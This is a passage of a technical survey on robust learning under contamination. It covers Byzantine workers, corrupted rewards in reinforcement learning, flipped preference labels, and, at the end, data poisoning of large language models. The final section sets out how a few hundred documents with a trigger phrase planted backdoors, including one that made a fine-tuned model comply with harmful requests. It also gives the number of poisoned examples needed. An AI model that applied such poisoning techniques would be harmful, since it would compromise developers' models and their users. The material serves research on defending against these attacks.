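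The rate for the median assumes that each coordinate of the gradient has bounded skewness, and the rate for the trimmed mean assumes that each coordinate has tails that fall off at least exponentially. If the only assumption is a variance of at most σ² in every direction, both methods can have errors of order σ√(εd), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), compared with an optimum of σ√ε.

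Even under the stronger assumptions, small errors in every coordinate add up to a floor of order ε√(d/s). This floor is large for a large model, but the ordinary sampling error √(d/N) also grows with √d, and the ratio of the floor to the sampling error is f/√n. With 100 workers, contamination therefore adds less error than sampling noise as long as fewer than ten workers are Byzantine, up to constants. This helps explain why such a simple method is still used despite criticism that its error depends on dimension.

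### Filtering the workers' gradients

Su and Xu (2018), in *Securing Distributed Machine Learning in High Dimensions*, replace the coordinate-wise rules with iterative filtering, a relative of the filter for means. The final error is of order

√(f/N) + √(d/N).

The first term equals √(ε/s), the filter's √ε rate applied to worker gradients with standard deviation 1/√s. It doesn't grow with d. An earlier method based on the geometric median-of-means has error of order √(df/N).

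Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and is trained by 100 workers with 10,000 examples each, and ten of the workers are Byzantine. All the errors below ignore constants. The sampling error is 0.1. Contamination adds 0.003 with filtering and 0.1 with the trimmed mean, which needs stronger assumptions. The geometric median's total error is 0.32. Filtering has a worse dependence on ε than the trimmed mean, but this matters little in high dimensions.

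Su and Xu designed their method for systems in which communication is the bottleneck. Each worker uses all its local data in every round, so gradient descent converges in a number of rounds proportional to log N. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch at each step, would need many more rounds.

Because the workers reuse their data, Su and Xu bound the covariance of the honest gradients at all values of θ at once. Their adversary may corrupt different workers in different rounds, but a worker it stops corrupting behaves normally again. The server still needs an upper bound on f.

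### Small shifts that add up

Early defences looked for vectors far from the rest. Yin and colleagues had warned that Byzantine messages of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage. In 2019 Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg used this idea in an attack, *A Little Is Enough*, which has become a standard test. The Byzantine workers coordinate and all send roughly the honest average plus a small shift that stays within the normal spread of honest gradients. The attack in 400 dimensions, with all outliers at (1, 1, …, 1), had the same structure.

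Krum can fail badly with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. Suppose the honest gradients have independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and the four attackers all send the true gradient plus σ in every coordinate. When the dimension d is high, the squared distance from an honest vector to any other vector is close to 2dσ². Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 11 nearest neighbours, so an honest vector scores about 22dσ². An attacker's vector has three neighbours identical to it and scores only about 16dσ², so Krum picks the attackers' vector.

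The trimmed mean also removes only part of this shift. In each coordinate, about two of the 13 honest values lie above the attackers' values. Dropping the top four values removes those two and two of the attackers', so the attackers' other two stay in the average. Dropping the bottom four removes only honest values.

In a single round, the attackers' vector is no worse than one honest worker's gradient, since both are about σ√d from the true gradient. The harm comes from repeating the same shift every round. Over 100 rounds, a constant shift adds up to 100 times its size in one round, while honest errors add up to only about ten times the error of one round because they point in a new random direction each time.

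### Why momentum helps

An aggregation rule that treats each round in isolation cannot fix this. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites a lower bound of order εV on the squared length of the final gradient for methods that ignore which worker sent which vector. Here V is the noise variance of one honest gradient, summed over all coordinates. The bound holds even if all honest workers draw from the same distribution.

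*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) uses the workers' history instead. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its stochastic gradients, its momentum, and sends that:

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient.

If θ barely moves, averaging leaves the true gradient unchanged and multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). At β = 0.9 the standard deviation falls to 23 percent of its former value, and at β = 0.99 to 7 percent. The honest vectors then lie much closer together, so attackers must shrink their shift by the same factor to stay among them.

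The averaging has to happen separately for each worker, before aggregation. If the server instead averaged the aggregated gradients over time, the random errors would shrink but a constant shift would not. Momentum also has a drawback, because it includes gradients from old parameters. In the analysis by Ruan and colleagues, 1 − β is proportional to the step size, so longer averaging requires smaller steps.

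*Learning from History* combined momentum with centred clipping. The server starts from a guess at the average and subtracts it from each worker's vector. It shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed clipping length, then moves the guess by a multiple of the combined differences. It may repeat these steps several times. The clipping limits the influence of distant vectors. In the paper's experiments, clipping lengths from 0.1 to 1,000 made little difference to the final accuracy, although the theoretical choice depends on the unknown variance of the honest vectors.

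*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) averages each worker's momentum a second time, which roughly halves the variance again when the averaging is slow. A variant that corrects old gradients for the change in θ reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a gradient of length a from order a⁻⁴ to order a⁻³. The workers also send only the largest coordinates of each change, which reduces communication.

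### When honest workers disagree

Momentum removes noise, but it can't remove differences between the honest workers' data. The earlier argument with two explanations for the same data applies to whole workers too. Suppose n − f workers report the loss ½θ² and the other f report ½(θ − A)². The server sees everything the workers could tell it and still has two explanations:

- The f workers who prefer A are Byzantine. All honest workers agree, and the best parameter is 0.
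- The f workers who prefer A are honest, and f of those who prefer 0 are Byzantine. The best parameter is fA/(n − f).

Let G² be the average squared difference between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. It is zero under the first explanation and A²f(n − 2f)/(n − f)² under the second. The squared distance between the two optima is therefore G²f/(n − 2f). Any answer misses one of them by at least half the distance, and since the curvature is 1, the honest gradient there satisfies

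‖honest gradient‖² ≥ (G²/4) × f/(n − 2f).

This floor is the same as the one for gradients with bounded variance, with G in place of σ. The difficulty now is telling whether a hospital that sends an unusual gradient is corrupted or is honest and has unusual data.

The disagreement can also change during training. Suppose half the honest workers have inputs with variance 1 and half have inputs with variance 4, and all share the same best regression parameter. At distance Δ from it, their gradients are Δ and 4Δ. They agree at the solution but disagree more and more away from it, so no fixed G² covers every θ. Recent papers therefore assume that the average squared disagreement is at most

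G² + B²‖∇R‖²,

where R is now the average of the honest workers' risks. In this example G is 0 and B² is 0.36.

The error floor of a particular method also depends on how robust its aggregation rule is. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) introduced the measure of robustness that most recent papers use. A rule has robustness coefficient ν if, for every group of n − f vectors that might be the honest ones, the squared distance between the rule's output and the group's average is at most ν times the average squared distance of the group's members from that average. If workers compute exact gradients, the squared error of the aggregated gradient is at most ν(G² + B²‖∇R‖²).

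Descent with an inexact gradient can stall only where the error is at least as long as the true gradient. Here that means ‖∇R‖² ≤ νG² + νB²‖∇R‖², which rearranges to

‖∇R‖² ≤ νG²/(1 − νB²),

provided νB² is below 1. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, make this reduction general, so that results about inexact gradients carry over to Byzantine workers without new proofs.

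The coefficient ν can't be smaller than f/(n − 2f). In the example with two explanations, a robust rule has to return the gradient on which n − f workers agree, because they might be all the honest ones. Under the second explanation its squared error is then G²f/(n − 2f). Inserting this value of ν into the floor gives

fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f).

Gaucher and colleagues cite a lower bound for all distributed algorithms that agrees with this result up to a factor of four. The bound becomes infinite at f/n = 1/(2 + B²), so the breakdown point is 50 percent when B is 0, 33 percent when B² is 1 and 10 percent when B² is 8.

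### Tight bounds for stochastic gradients

Ruan and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds when the workers' gradients also contain noise. Without momentum, the floor on the squared gradient is of order

ν(V + G²)/(1 − νB²).

If each worker uses momentum, V disappears from the error floor and only νG²/(1 − νB²) remains. Momentum does not change the rate of convergence. After T steps, the part of the error that training can remove is of order 1/√T for a general smooth risk, and 1/T if the squared gradient norm is always at least proportional to the excess risk.

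To prove the lower bounds, Ruan and colleagues construct an aggregation rule that has coefficient ν and errs in a harmful direction at every step. The bounds are therefore "unavoidable" only in the sense that no analysis using ν alone can improve on them. A particular rule, such as the trimmed mean, may still do better than its coefficient implies.

Experiments also tested the theory, without any attacks, on 17 workers that trained a small network on MNIST. With different data on each worker and batches of 64, momentum made almost no difference, and all the robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging over honest workers. With similar data on each worker and batches of a single example, the methods without momentum did much worse than plain averaging, while those with momentum came close to it. Robust rules distort the average even when every worker is honest, because they discount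 unusual workers that might be attackers.

With four Byzantine workers, momentum helped under all three attacks tested, including *A Little Is Enough*, but the gap caused by differences in the workers' data remained. The results were similar for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. These models are small by current standards, so the results are a better test of the theory than a guide to how a large training run would behave.

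### How the aggregation rules compare

The table gives upper bounds on ν for common rules with 40 workers. The bound for Krum comes from *Fixing by Mixing* and applies to a slight variant that uses n − f neighbours. The other bounds are the ones Gaucher and colleagues list.

| Rule | Bound on ν | f = 1 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible value | f/(n − 2f) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Huber-type aggregator | 2f/(n − 3f) | 0.05 | 0.29 |
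| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | x(1 + x), with x = 6f/(n − 2f) | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.2 | 6.8 |

For Krum and the medians, the bound stays above 4 no matter how small the share of Byzantine workers is. Krum outputs one worker's vector, which differs from the honest average even when nobody attacks. A median can differ from the average for the same reason that the median of skewed data differs from its mean.

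The Huber-type aggregator extends Huber's 1964 clipping to vectors, and centred clipping approximates it with a fixed clipping length. Gaucher and colleagues set the length at each iteration to the distance from the current guess to the 2f-th farthest of the n workers' vectors, where f is the number of Byzantine workers. At least f of the 2f farthest vectors must be honest, and each is at least the clipping length away from the guess. The combined pull of the Byzantine workers is at most f times the clipping length, so it can't exceed the combined distance of f of these honest vectors. The proof can therefore bound all the damage by distances to honest vectors. Each iteration multiplies the squared error of the starting guess by about 2f/(n − f), or 0.22 for 40 workers and f = 4. The method requires f but not the variance of the honest vectors.

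Gaucher and colleagues consider a guarantee useful when ν < 1. The Huber-type aggregator meets this condition when n > 5f. They say the trimmed mean needs about n > 25f, although the coefficient they list for it gives about n > 12f. With 100 workers, the Huber-type aggregator can tolerate 19 Byzantine workers, while the trimmed mean can tolerate three under the stated requirement or eight under the listed coefficient.

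Mixing the vectors first can improve the weaker rules. In *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the vector itself, and then applies the rule. By Gaucher and colleagues' bound, this changes ν to (1 + ν) × 8f/(n − f). For Krum with 40 workers, the bound falls from 6.2 to 1.5 at f = 1 but doesn't improve at f = 4. With 400 workers and f = 4, it falls from 6.1 to 0.6.

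All these coefficients compare the error with the spread of the honest vectors summed over all coordinates, which obscures how the error depends on the dimension d. Filtering instead bounds the error by the spread in the direction where it is largest. If the spread is equal in all directions, the sum is d times larger than this, so a rule with a small ν can still be far from optimal in high dimensions.

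Gaucher and colleagues also use their reduction to cut communication. The number of rounds their accelerated method needs is proportional to the square root of the condition number instead of the condition number itself. At a condition number of 100, that means ten times fewer rounds, ignoring constants. But the relative error νB² must stay below about 0.1 instead of 1, so the method tolerates fewer Byzantine workers. In their experiments on MNIST, the accelerated methods were faster but failed at lower contamination rates. If the server has a dataset that resembles the workers' data, it can do more of the optimisation itself between rounds, which cuts communication without this loss of robustness.

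### Byzantine workers and poisoned data

A corrupted worker may also follow the protocol but use bad data. This data poisoning is a special case of Byzantine behaviour, since a Byzantine worker could send the same gradients. The guarantees for training error are of the same order in both cases, but *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned data to the model's performance on new data.

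The proof relies on uniform stability, the largest amount by which the expected loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. An algorithm that is very sensitive to single examples may fit its training data well but do badly on other data. For convex losses with bounded slope, the proof shows that f poisoned workers out of n add instability of order f/(n − f) per step, while Byzantine workers add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when f is at least n/3. Both results use a rule that averages the set of n − f gradients with the smallest maximum variance in any direction.

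In an example with 15 workers, five are corrupt, and the model has a single parameter whose gradient is between −1 and 1 on any dataset. Five honest workers send +1 and five send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. If the five corrupt workers are Byzantine and send 2, the group of ten with the smallest variance consists of them and the honest workers at +1, with a variance of 0.25 and an average of 1.5. Poisoned workers couldn't push the average above 1, because no dataset produces a gradient above 1.

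Byzantine workers can also base what they send on the gradients they observe. If one honest example changes, the gradient shifts slightly, and they can respond by switching from their attack to sending enormous values. The aggregation rule then discards those values and the model follows the honest average, so changing one example can send training along a completely different path. Poisoned workers can't respond in this way because their datasets are fixed before training starts.

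On the distributions that Boudou and colleagues construct, the ratio of the generalisation error under Byzantine attacks to that under poisoning is at least of order (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)), where f of the n workers are corrupt. This expression equals 2 when five of 15 workers are corrupt and about 3 when seven are. When f is below n/3, they have no proof that the gap grows beyond a constant factor. In simulations with 15 workers, Byzantine attacks caused substantially larger errors than the worst poisoning at every f from 1 to 7, but they used the same artificial problem as the proof.

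This difference is a reason to verify the workers' computations. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a worker show that its gradient comes from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A corrupt worker could then only poison its own dataset. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because a worker could give a valid proof for a gradient computed from false data.

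## Reinforcement learning from corrupted data

In every case so far, the clean examples come from a fixed source, and only their gradients change with the parameters. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own data. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A run of such steps is an episode. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value. If every reward is at most 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

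The clean distribution depends on the policy that collects the data. A robot that can barely stand produces episodes of falling over, and once it has learned to walk, it reaches states that never appeared in its early data. Huber's mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ has a single P, so it can't describe a whole training run. Each iteration t has its own clean distribution Pₜ and contamination rate εₜ. Outliers in one iteration change the policy, which changes the clean data in the next. An adversary limited to a fixed total amount of corruption can also save it for the iterations where it does the most damage.

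### A limit for every algorithm

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider an adversary close to the one in strong contamination. This adversary knows the environment and the learning algorithm, watches every step, and can replace the reward and the next state with arbitrary values in at most a fraction ε of the episodes.

No algorithm can guarantee a policy within less than ε/(2(1 − γ)) of the best value against this adversary. The proof uses two environments in which the agent chooses once between two actions. The second action leads with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. The first action leads to the rewarding state with probability (1 − ε)/2 in one environment and (1 + ε)/2 in the other, so it is the worse action in the first environment and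 the better one in the second. Choosing the worse action lowers the expected value by about ε/2 times 1/(1 − γ).

To make the first environment look like the second, the adversary redirects the agent to the rewarding state in a fraction of about ε of the episodes. The number of redirected episodes is random and exceeds the adversary's budget with probability at most 1/2. When it stays within the budget, the agent can only guess which environment it is in, so it fails with probability at least 1/4 in one of them. At ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.5 percent of the largest possible value.

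### Why bounded rewards do limited harm

The natural policy gradient (NPG) method turns each update into a regression:

1. Run many episodes with the current policy. Each supplies a feature vector x, which describes a state and an action, and a return y, which is the total reward from that point on.
2. Fit y ≈ w·x by least squares, with the length of w limited to W.
3. Add a multiple of w to the policy's parameters, which makes actions with a high predicted return more likely.

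The analysis assumes that expected returns are exactly linear in the features and that feature vectors have length at most 1. The average shortfall from the best value over T iterations is then at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T, plus the average over the iterations of

√(4Aκeₜ/(1 − γ)³).

Here A is the number of actions and eₜ is the mean squared error of the predicted returns in iteration t. The factor κ is large if the agent's starting states poorly cover the situations that the best policy encounters. Contamination enters only through eₜ.

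If the corrupted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the returns and the per-example gradients of the regression are bounded with high probability. Corrupting a share εₜ of the examples then shifts the average gradient by at most a constant multiple of εₜ. Because the squared loss is convex and w is bounded, eₜ is also of order εₜ, apart from sampling error. The square root in the formula turns this into √εₜ.

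The adversary gains nothing against this bound by concentrating its corruption in a few iterations. The average of √εₜ is 0.1 if it corrupts 1 percent of the episodes in every iteration, but only 0.01 if it corrupts all the episodes in one iteration out of a hundred and none in the others. Ordinary NPG therefore finds a policy whose shortfall is of order √ε, without a robust estimator or knowledge of ε.

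### Filtering unbounded rewards

If the adversary can report a reward of any size, a single episode can turn w in any direction. Filtered policy gradient (FPG) replaces least squares with Sever, which filters examples by their gradients and refits. Sever leaves a gradient error of order √εₜ, so eₜ is also of order √εₜ for a convex loss. The shortfall scales with the square root of eₜ, which makes it of order ε^(1/4).

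In some iterations, εₜ may exceed c, the highest corruption rate that Sever can handle. This can happen in at most a fraction ε/c of the iterations, and the cap on the length of w limits the harm in each.

Sever has a better guarantee, with eₜ of order εₜ, when the loss curves upwards in every direction, but using it here would make the bound depend on the dimension d. Feature vectors of length at most 1 can't have an average square above 1/d in every direction, so the curvature would be at most of order 1/d and the shortfall would grow at least as √(dε). At ε = 0.01, ignoring other factors, this is smaller than ε^(1/4), which doesn't depend on d, only for fewer than ten features.

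Both results need starting states that cover the environment well. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a method that explores by itself, using a reward bonus for situations that earlier policies rarely visited. For a target shortfall of a, it must explore so widely that bounded corruption adds about d²ε/a⁶ to the shortfall. Setting a = ε^(1/7) makes a equal to ε/a⁶, which gives the rate in the last row of the table.

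| Setting | Order of the shortfall | At ε = 0.01, other factors omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 |
| NPG, corrupted rewards between 0 and 1 | ε^(1/2) | 0.10 |
| FPG, corrupted rewards of any size | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| NPG with exploration, bounded corruption | d²ε^(1/7) | 0.52d² |

The omitted factors are large. FPG's bound also contains 1/(1 − γ)², while a shortfall cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and every other factor equal to 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 10⁻⁸. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can close the gap between ε^(1/4) and the lower bound of order ε.

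### Simulated robots

The experiments used six tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent controls the joints of a robot. Zhang and colleagues added Sever to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a relative of NPG that trains a neural network. This version takes an upper bound on ε as an input, although the theory doesn't require one. The adversary corrupted 1 percent of the episodes by multiplying their rewards by −δ. For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues picked the most harmful δ from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

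TRPO failed completely on all six tasks at δ = 64. FPG did about as well under attack as TRPO did on clean data. In a separate run with δ = 100, TRPO taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards, while FPG taught it to run forwards. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, TRPO withstood δ up to 4.

A short calculation suggests why. If 1 percent of the returns change from y to −δy, the fitted w shrinks to 0.99 − 0.01δ times its original length. At δ = 4, w is still 95 percent of its original length, so little changes. At δ = 64 it is 35 percent, and its direction reverses only above δ = 99. But at δ = 64 the root-mean-square size of the returns also grows more than sixfold, so the added noise probably caused much of the damage.

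These attacks were easier for FPG to handle than the worst case. They changed only rewards and were not designed to evade the filter, which detected a larger share of the corrupted data as δ rose. Zhang and colleagues also say that the size of Sever's gradient matrix is an obstacle for large networks.

### Q-learning in batches

Q-learning can avoid the moving clean distribution, because it can learn the best policy from data that a different, fixed policy collects. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The correct table satisfies

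Q(s, a) = average reward + γ × average of the largest entry for the next state.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies Huber's model to each step. With probability εᵣ an adversary replaces the reward, and with probability εₛ it replaces the observed next state. The steps it can corrupt are chosen at random, but it can pick the false values after seeing the whole history, whereas Huber's model draws them from a fixed contaminating distribution Q.

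These rates are per step, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure corruption per episode. If an adversary corrupts each step with probability 0.01, about 63 percent of episodes with 100 steps contain at least one corrupted step.

The algorithm updates the table only once per batch:

1. Freeze the table and collect a batch of steps.
2. For each state and action, estimate the average reward with a trimmed mean that sets two cutoffs from one half of the rewards, clips the other half to them and averages it.
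3. Look up the largest table entry for each observed next state, clip these numbers to a known range, and average them.
4. Clip the reward estimate to a preset range as well, add γ times the average from step 3, and move the table entry part of the way towards the result.

Freezing the table serves the same purpose as using fresh data in robust gradient descent. Given the frozen table, the clean numbers in a batch are independent draws with a fixed mean, so the guarantees for mean estimation apply.

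With high probability, every entry of the final table is within a statistical error plus an error floor of its correct value. The statistical error is of order 1/√(λT), ignoring logarithms and powers of 1/(1 − γ), where T is the number of steps and λ is the frequency of the rarest combination of state and action. The floor is of the order of the larger of

√εᵣ/(1 − γ) and εₛ/(1 − γ)²,

multiplied by the scale of the rewards. The first term has a square root because the clean rewards only need to have bounded variance. The numbers from step 3 have a known range, so a share εₛ of them can move their average by at most εₛ times its width. That width is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Errors from successive batches add up in a geometric series, as in robust gradient descent, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ) to both terms.

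If both rates are 0.01 and constants are omitted, both terms equal 1 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99, the terms are 10 and 100 and the largest possible value is 100, so the guarantee for corrupted states is vacuous.

If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the floor has the best possible order. An earlier method by Maity and Mitra updated the table after every step, and the contamination term in its bound was proportional to 1/λ, which is at least 4,000 when there are 4,000 combinations of state and action. The improvement relies on the random timing in Huber's model. If the agent visits all 4,000 combinations equally often, an adversary who could choose when to act could corrupt every visit to 40 of them by corrupting 1 percent of the steps.

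The proof assumes that the state at each step is drawn independently, although Maity and Mitra say that it extends to ordinary sequences of states. The algorithm requires the value of εᵣ, stores every sample in a batch, and works only when all the states can be listed in a table. Its formula also places each cutoff at least a fraction 12εᵣ of the way in from its end of the sorted rewards, so the lower cutoff stays below the upper one only if εᵣ is less than about 4 percent.

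In simulations on a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5, false rewards of −1,000,000 ruined ordinary Q-learning at contamination rates between 0.1 and 1 percent, while the robust version stayed near the correct Q-table. Clipping removes nearly all the influence of rewards that extreme, so this is an easy test. The simulations also went well outside the theorem's conditions. One used a contamination rate of 20 percent, and another used batches of 1,000 to 10,000 steps, although the theorem would require more than five million.

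### Measuring corruption by its total size

A bandit problem is reinforcement learning in which no state carries over from one round to the next. In each round the learner sees a set of options, picks one and receives a reward. Researchers usually measure success by regret, the total reward lost compared with always picking the best option. In *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, Tani and Futami (2026) limit the adversary by a budget C, the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the rewards.

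Their algorithm divides each prediction error by a scale that grows with C and with the learner's uncertainty about the chosen option, then applies Huber's loss. It takes one gradient-based step per round instead of refitting all past data. With noise of bounded variance, d features and T rounds, the regret is at most of order d√T + dC for C of at least 1, up to logarithmic factors. If the adversary changes a share ε of the rewards by 1 each, C is εT, and the bound on average regret per round never falls below order dε. A single false reward that is off by a million adds a million to C, so the guarantee is useless against the rare, enormous outliers that Huber's model allows.

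### Flipped human preferences

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. An attacker or a careless annotator can flip a comparison, marking the worse answer as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function, so each comparison contributes a gradient.

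Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study models whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the DPO loss currently assigns to the recorded preference. The gradient is β(p − 1)v, where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Flipping the comparison changes the gradient to βpv, a difference of βv that doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

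A defender can therefore compute the harm each flip could do, β‖v‖, before training. Flipping changes only the sign of v, so the attacker cannot alter this score. Yang and colleagues' Trim-K method assumes that at most K of N comparisons are flipped. It deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, whether or not anyone flipped them, and trains on the rest. A softer version lowers their weight instead.

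Trim-K and ordinary DPO both have an error of order K/N, or ε, in the average gradient, because each flip changes a gradient by a bounded amount. If feature vectors have length at most 1, that amount is at most 2β, so with β = 0.1 and 5 percent of comparisons flipped, the average gradient in ordinary DPO moves by at most 0.01. The worst-case bound for Trim-K is about 0.03, because deleting good comparisons also biases the gradient, and its explicit bound is never below the one for ordinary DPO. Trimming helps when a few comparisons have very high scores and deleting them barely changes the average clean gradient. In experiments on three preference datasets, hard trimming did help most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring comparisons.

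Yang and colleagues convert the gradient error into a parameter error by dividing it by the smallest curvature of the loss, which can be tiny. They also assume that training stays within a bounded region. Their tests on models that are not log-linear are small and preliminary.

Other work estimates the reward function robustly. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an agent that requests one comparison per episode and tries to do well in its worst outcomes, measured by the average over the worst share q. Their method gives comparisons different weights according to the uncertainty of the reward estimate. With d reward features and at most C flips in T episodes, the regret is of order

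(d/κ)√(T/q) + dC/(κq),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, where κ now depends on how preferences respond to differences in reward. If C = εT, the loss per episode has a floor of order dε/(κq). An agent that cares about its worst 10 percent of outcomes thus has a floor ten times as high as one that cares about the plain average. The result assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state.

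Some methods have no error floor because they assume milder corruption. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Zhao and Zhang, 2024) treats flipped labels as sparse outliers and fits them together with the reward, using a penalty that favours few outliers. The method recovers the true reward if the number of flips grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. This condition holds if flips grow as the square root of the number of comparisons, which would mean 1,000 flips in a million, but not if a constant 5 percent of labels are flipped.

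*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead models the probability that a preference label is flipped as a function of the comparison, and uses this model to correct the DPO loss. With unlimited data and the right flipping model, the corrected loss has the same minimiser as the loss on clean data. The flipping model also has to be learned, and the proof that this converges quickly assumes that learning starts from a reward model or policy that already reflects the true preferences. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip need not follow any such model.

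The attacker in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) is much stronger. It inspects the dataset and can change both the preferences and the recorded behaviour in a share ε of the comparisons. This is strong contamination, although the paper calls it "Huber contamination".

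## Poisoned training data for large language models

Developers pretrain large language models on text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may be adding a training example. This is close to Huber's model, because the attacker can't delete clean documents and the ones they add are only a tiny share of the total. Most of the attacks so far tried to raise a model's average error, but here the aim is to plant a backdoor, which the theory of robust gradients was not built to handle. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact and changes what the model does only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

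### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind up to that time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI company Anthropic and two universities. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and twice as many tokens per parameter. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random. The team ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

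Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the word SUDO in angle brackets and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, SUDO. Souly and colleagues measured this by the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when the text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

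The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. In Anthropic's published training curves, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total. The runs with 100 documents may have ended just short of that point.

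In further experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, while their share of the data, between 0.1 and 5 percent, made little difference. Putting many of them in the same batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

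The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate as

0.86 × n^(−0.86ᵏ).

By this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas could fit the same data.

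### Why a tiny gradient error is enough

For the largest model, ε is about 0.0000016 and √ε is about 0.0013. A robust estimator with the filter's √ε guarantee would return a gradient within about 0.0013σ of the clean one, ignoring constants. But the plain average is just as accurate unless the poisoned gradients lie, on average, more than 1/√ε ≈ 790 standard deviations from the clean mean. At such a low contamination rate, the guarantee adds little to ordinary training, under which the model learned the backdoor.

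A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts wx + ut, where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so with half the squared error as the loss, their gradient with respect to u is exactly zero. Let every poisoned example have x = 0, t = 1 and the label b, so that its gradient with respect to u is u − b. If training starts at u = 0 and takes one example at a time with step size η, then after k poisoned examples

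u = b(1 − (1 − η)ᵏ).

With η = 0.01, u reaches 63 percent of the attacker's target after 100 poisoned examples and 92 percent after 250, however many clean examples come in between. The attack adds only a tiny term, ε(u − b), to the average gradient, but no clean gradient opposes this term, and it points in the same direction throughout training.

The convergence theorem for robust gradient descent doesn't apply to this situation, because it requires the population risk to curve upwards in every direction. The risk doesn't depend on u, so its curvature in that direction is zero and any error there can accumulate.

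In real networks, unlike in the toy model, the same parameters serve many purposes, and clean training can disturb a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all its effect. The toy model also lacks the sudden onset seen in the experiments.

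### Contamination among inputs with the trigger

The contamination rate can be minute in the whole dataset and close to 100 percent in the part that matters to the attacker. Let A be a set of inputs, for instance all documents that contain the trigger. A draw from Huber's mixture is an outlier in A with probability εQ(A) and an inlier in A with probability (1 − ε)P(A). The contamination rate among inputs in A is therefore

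εQ(A)/((1 − ε)P(A) + εQ(A)).

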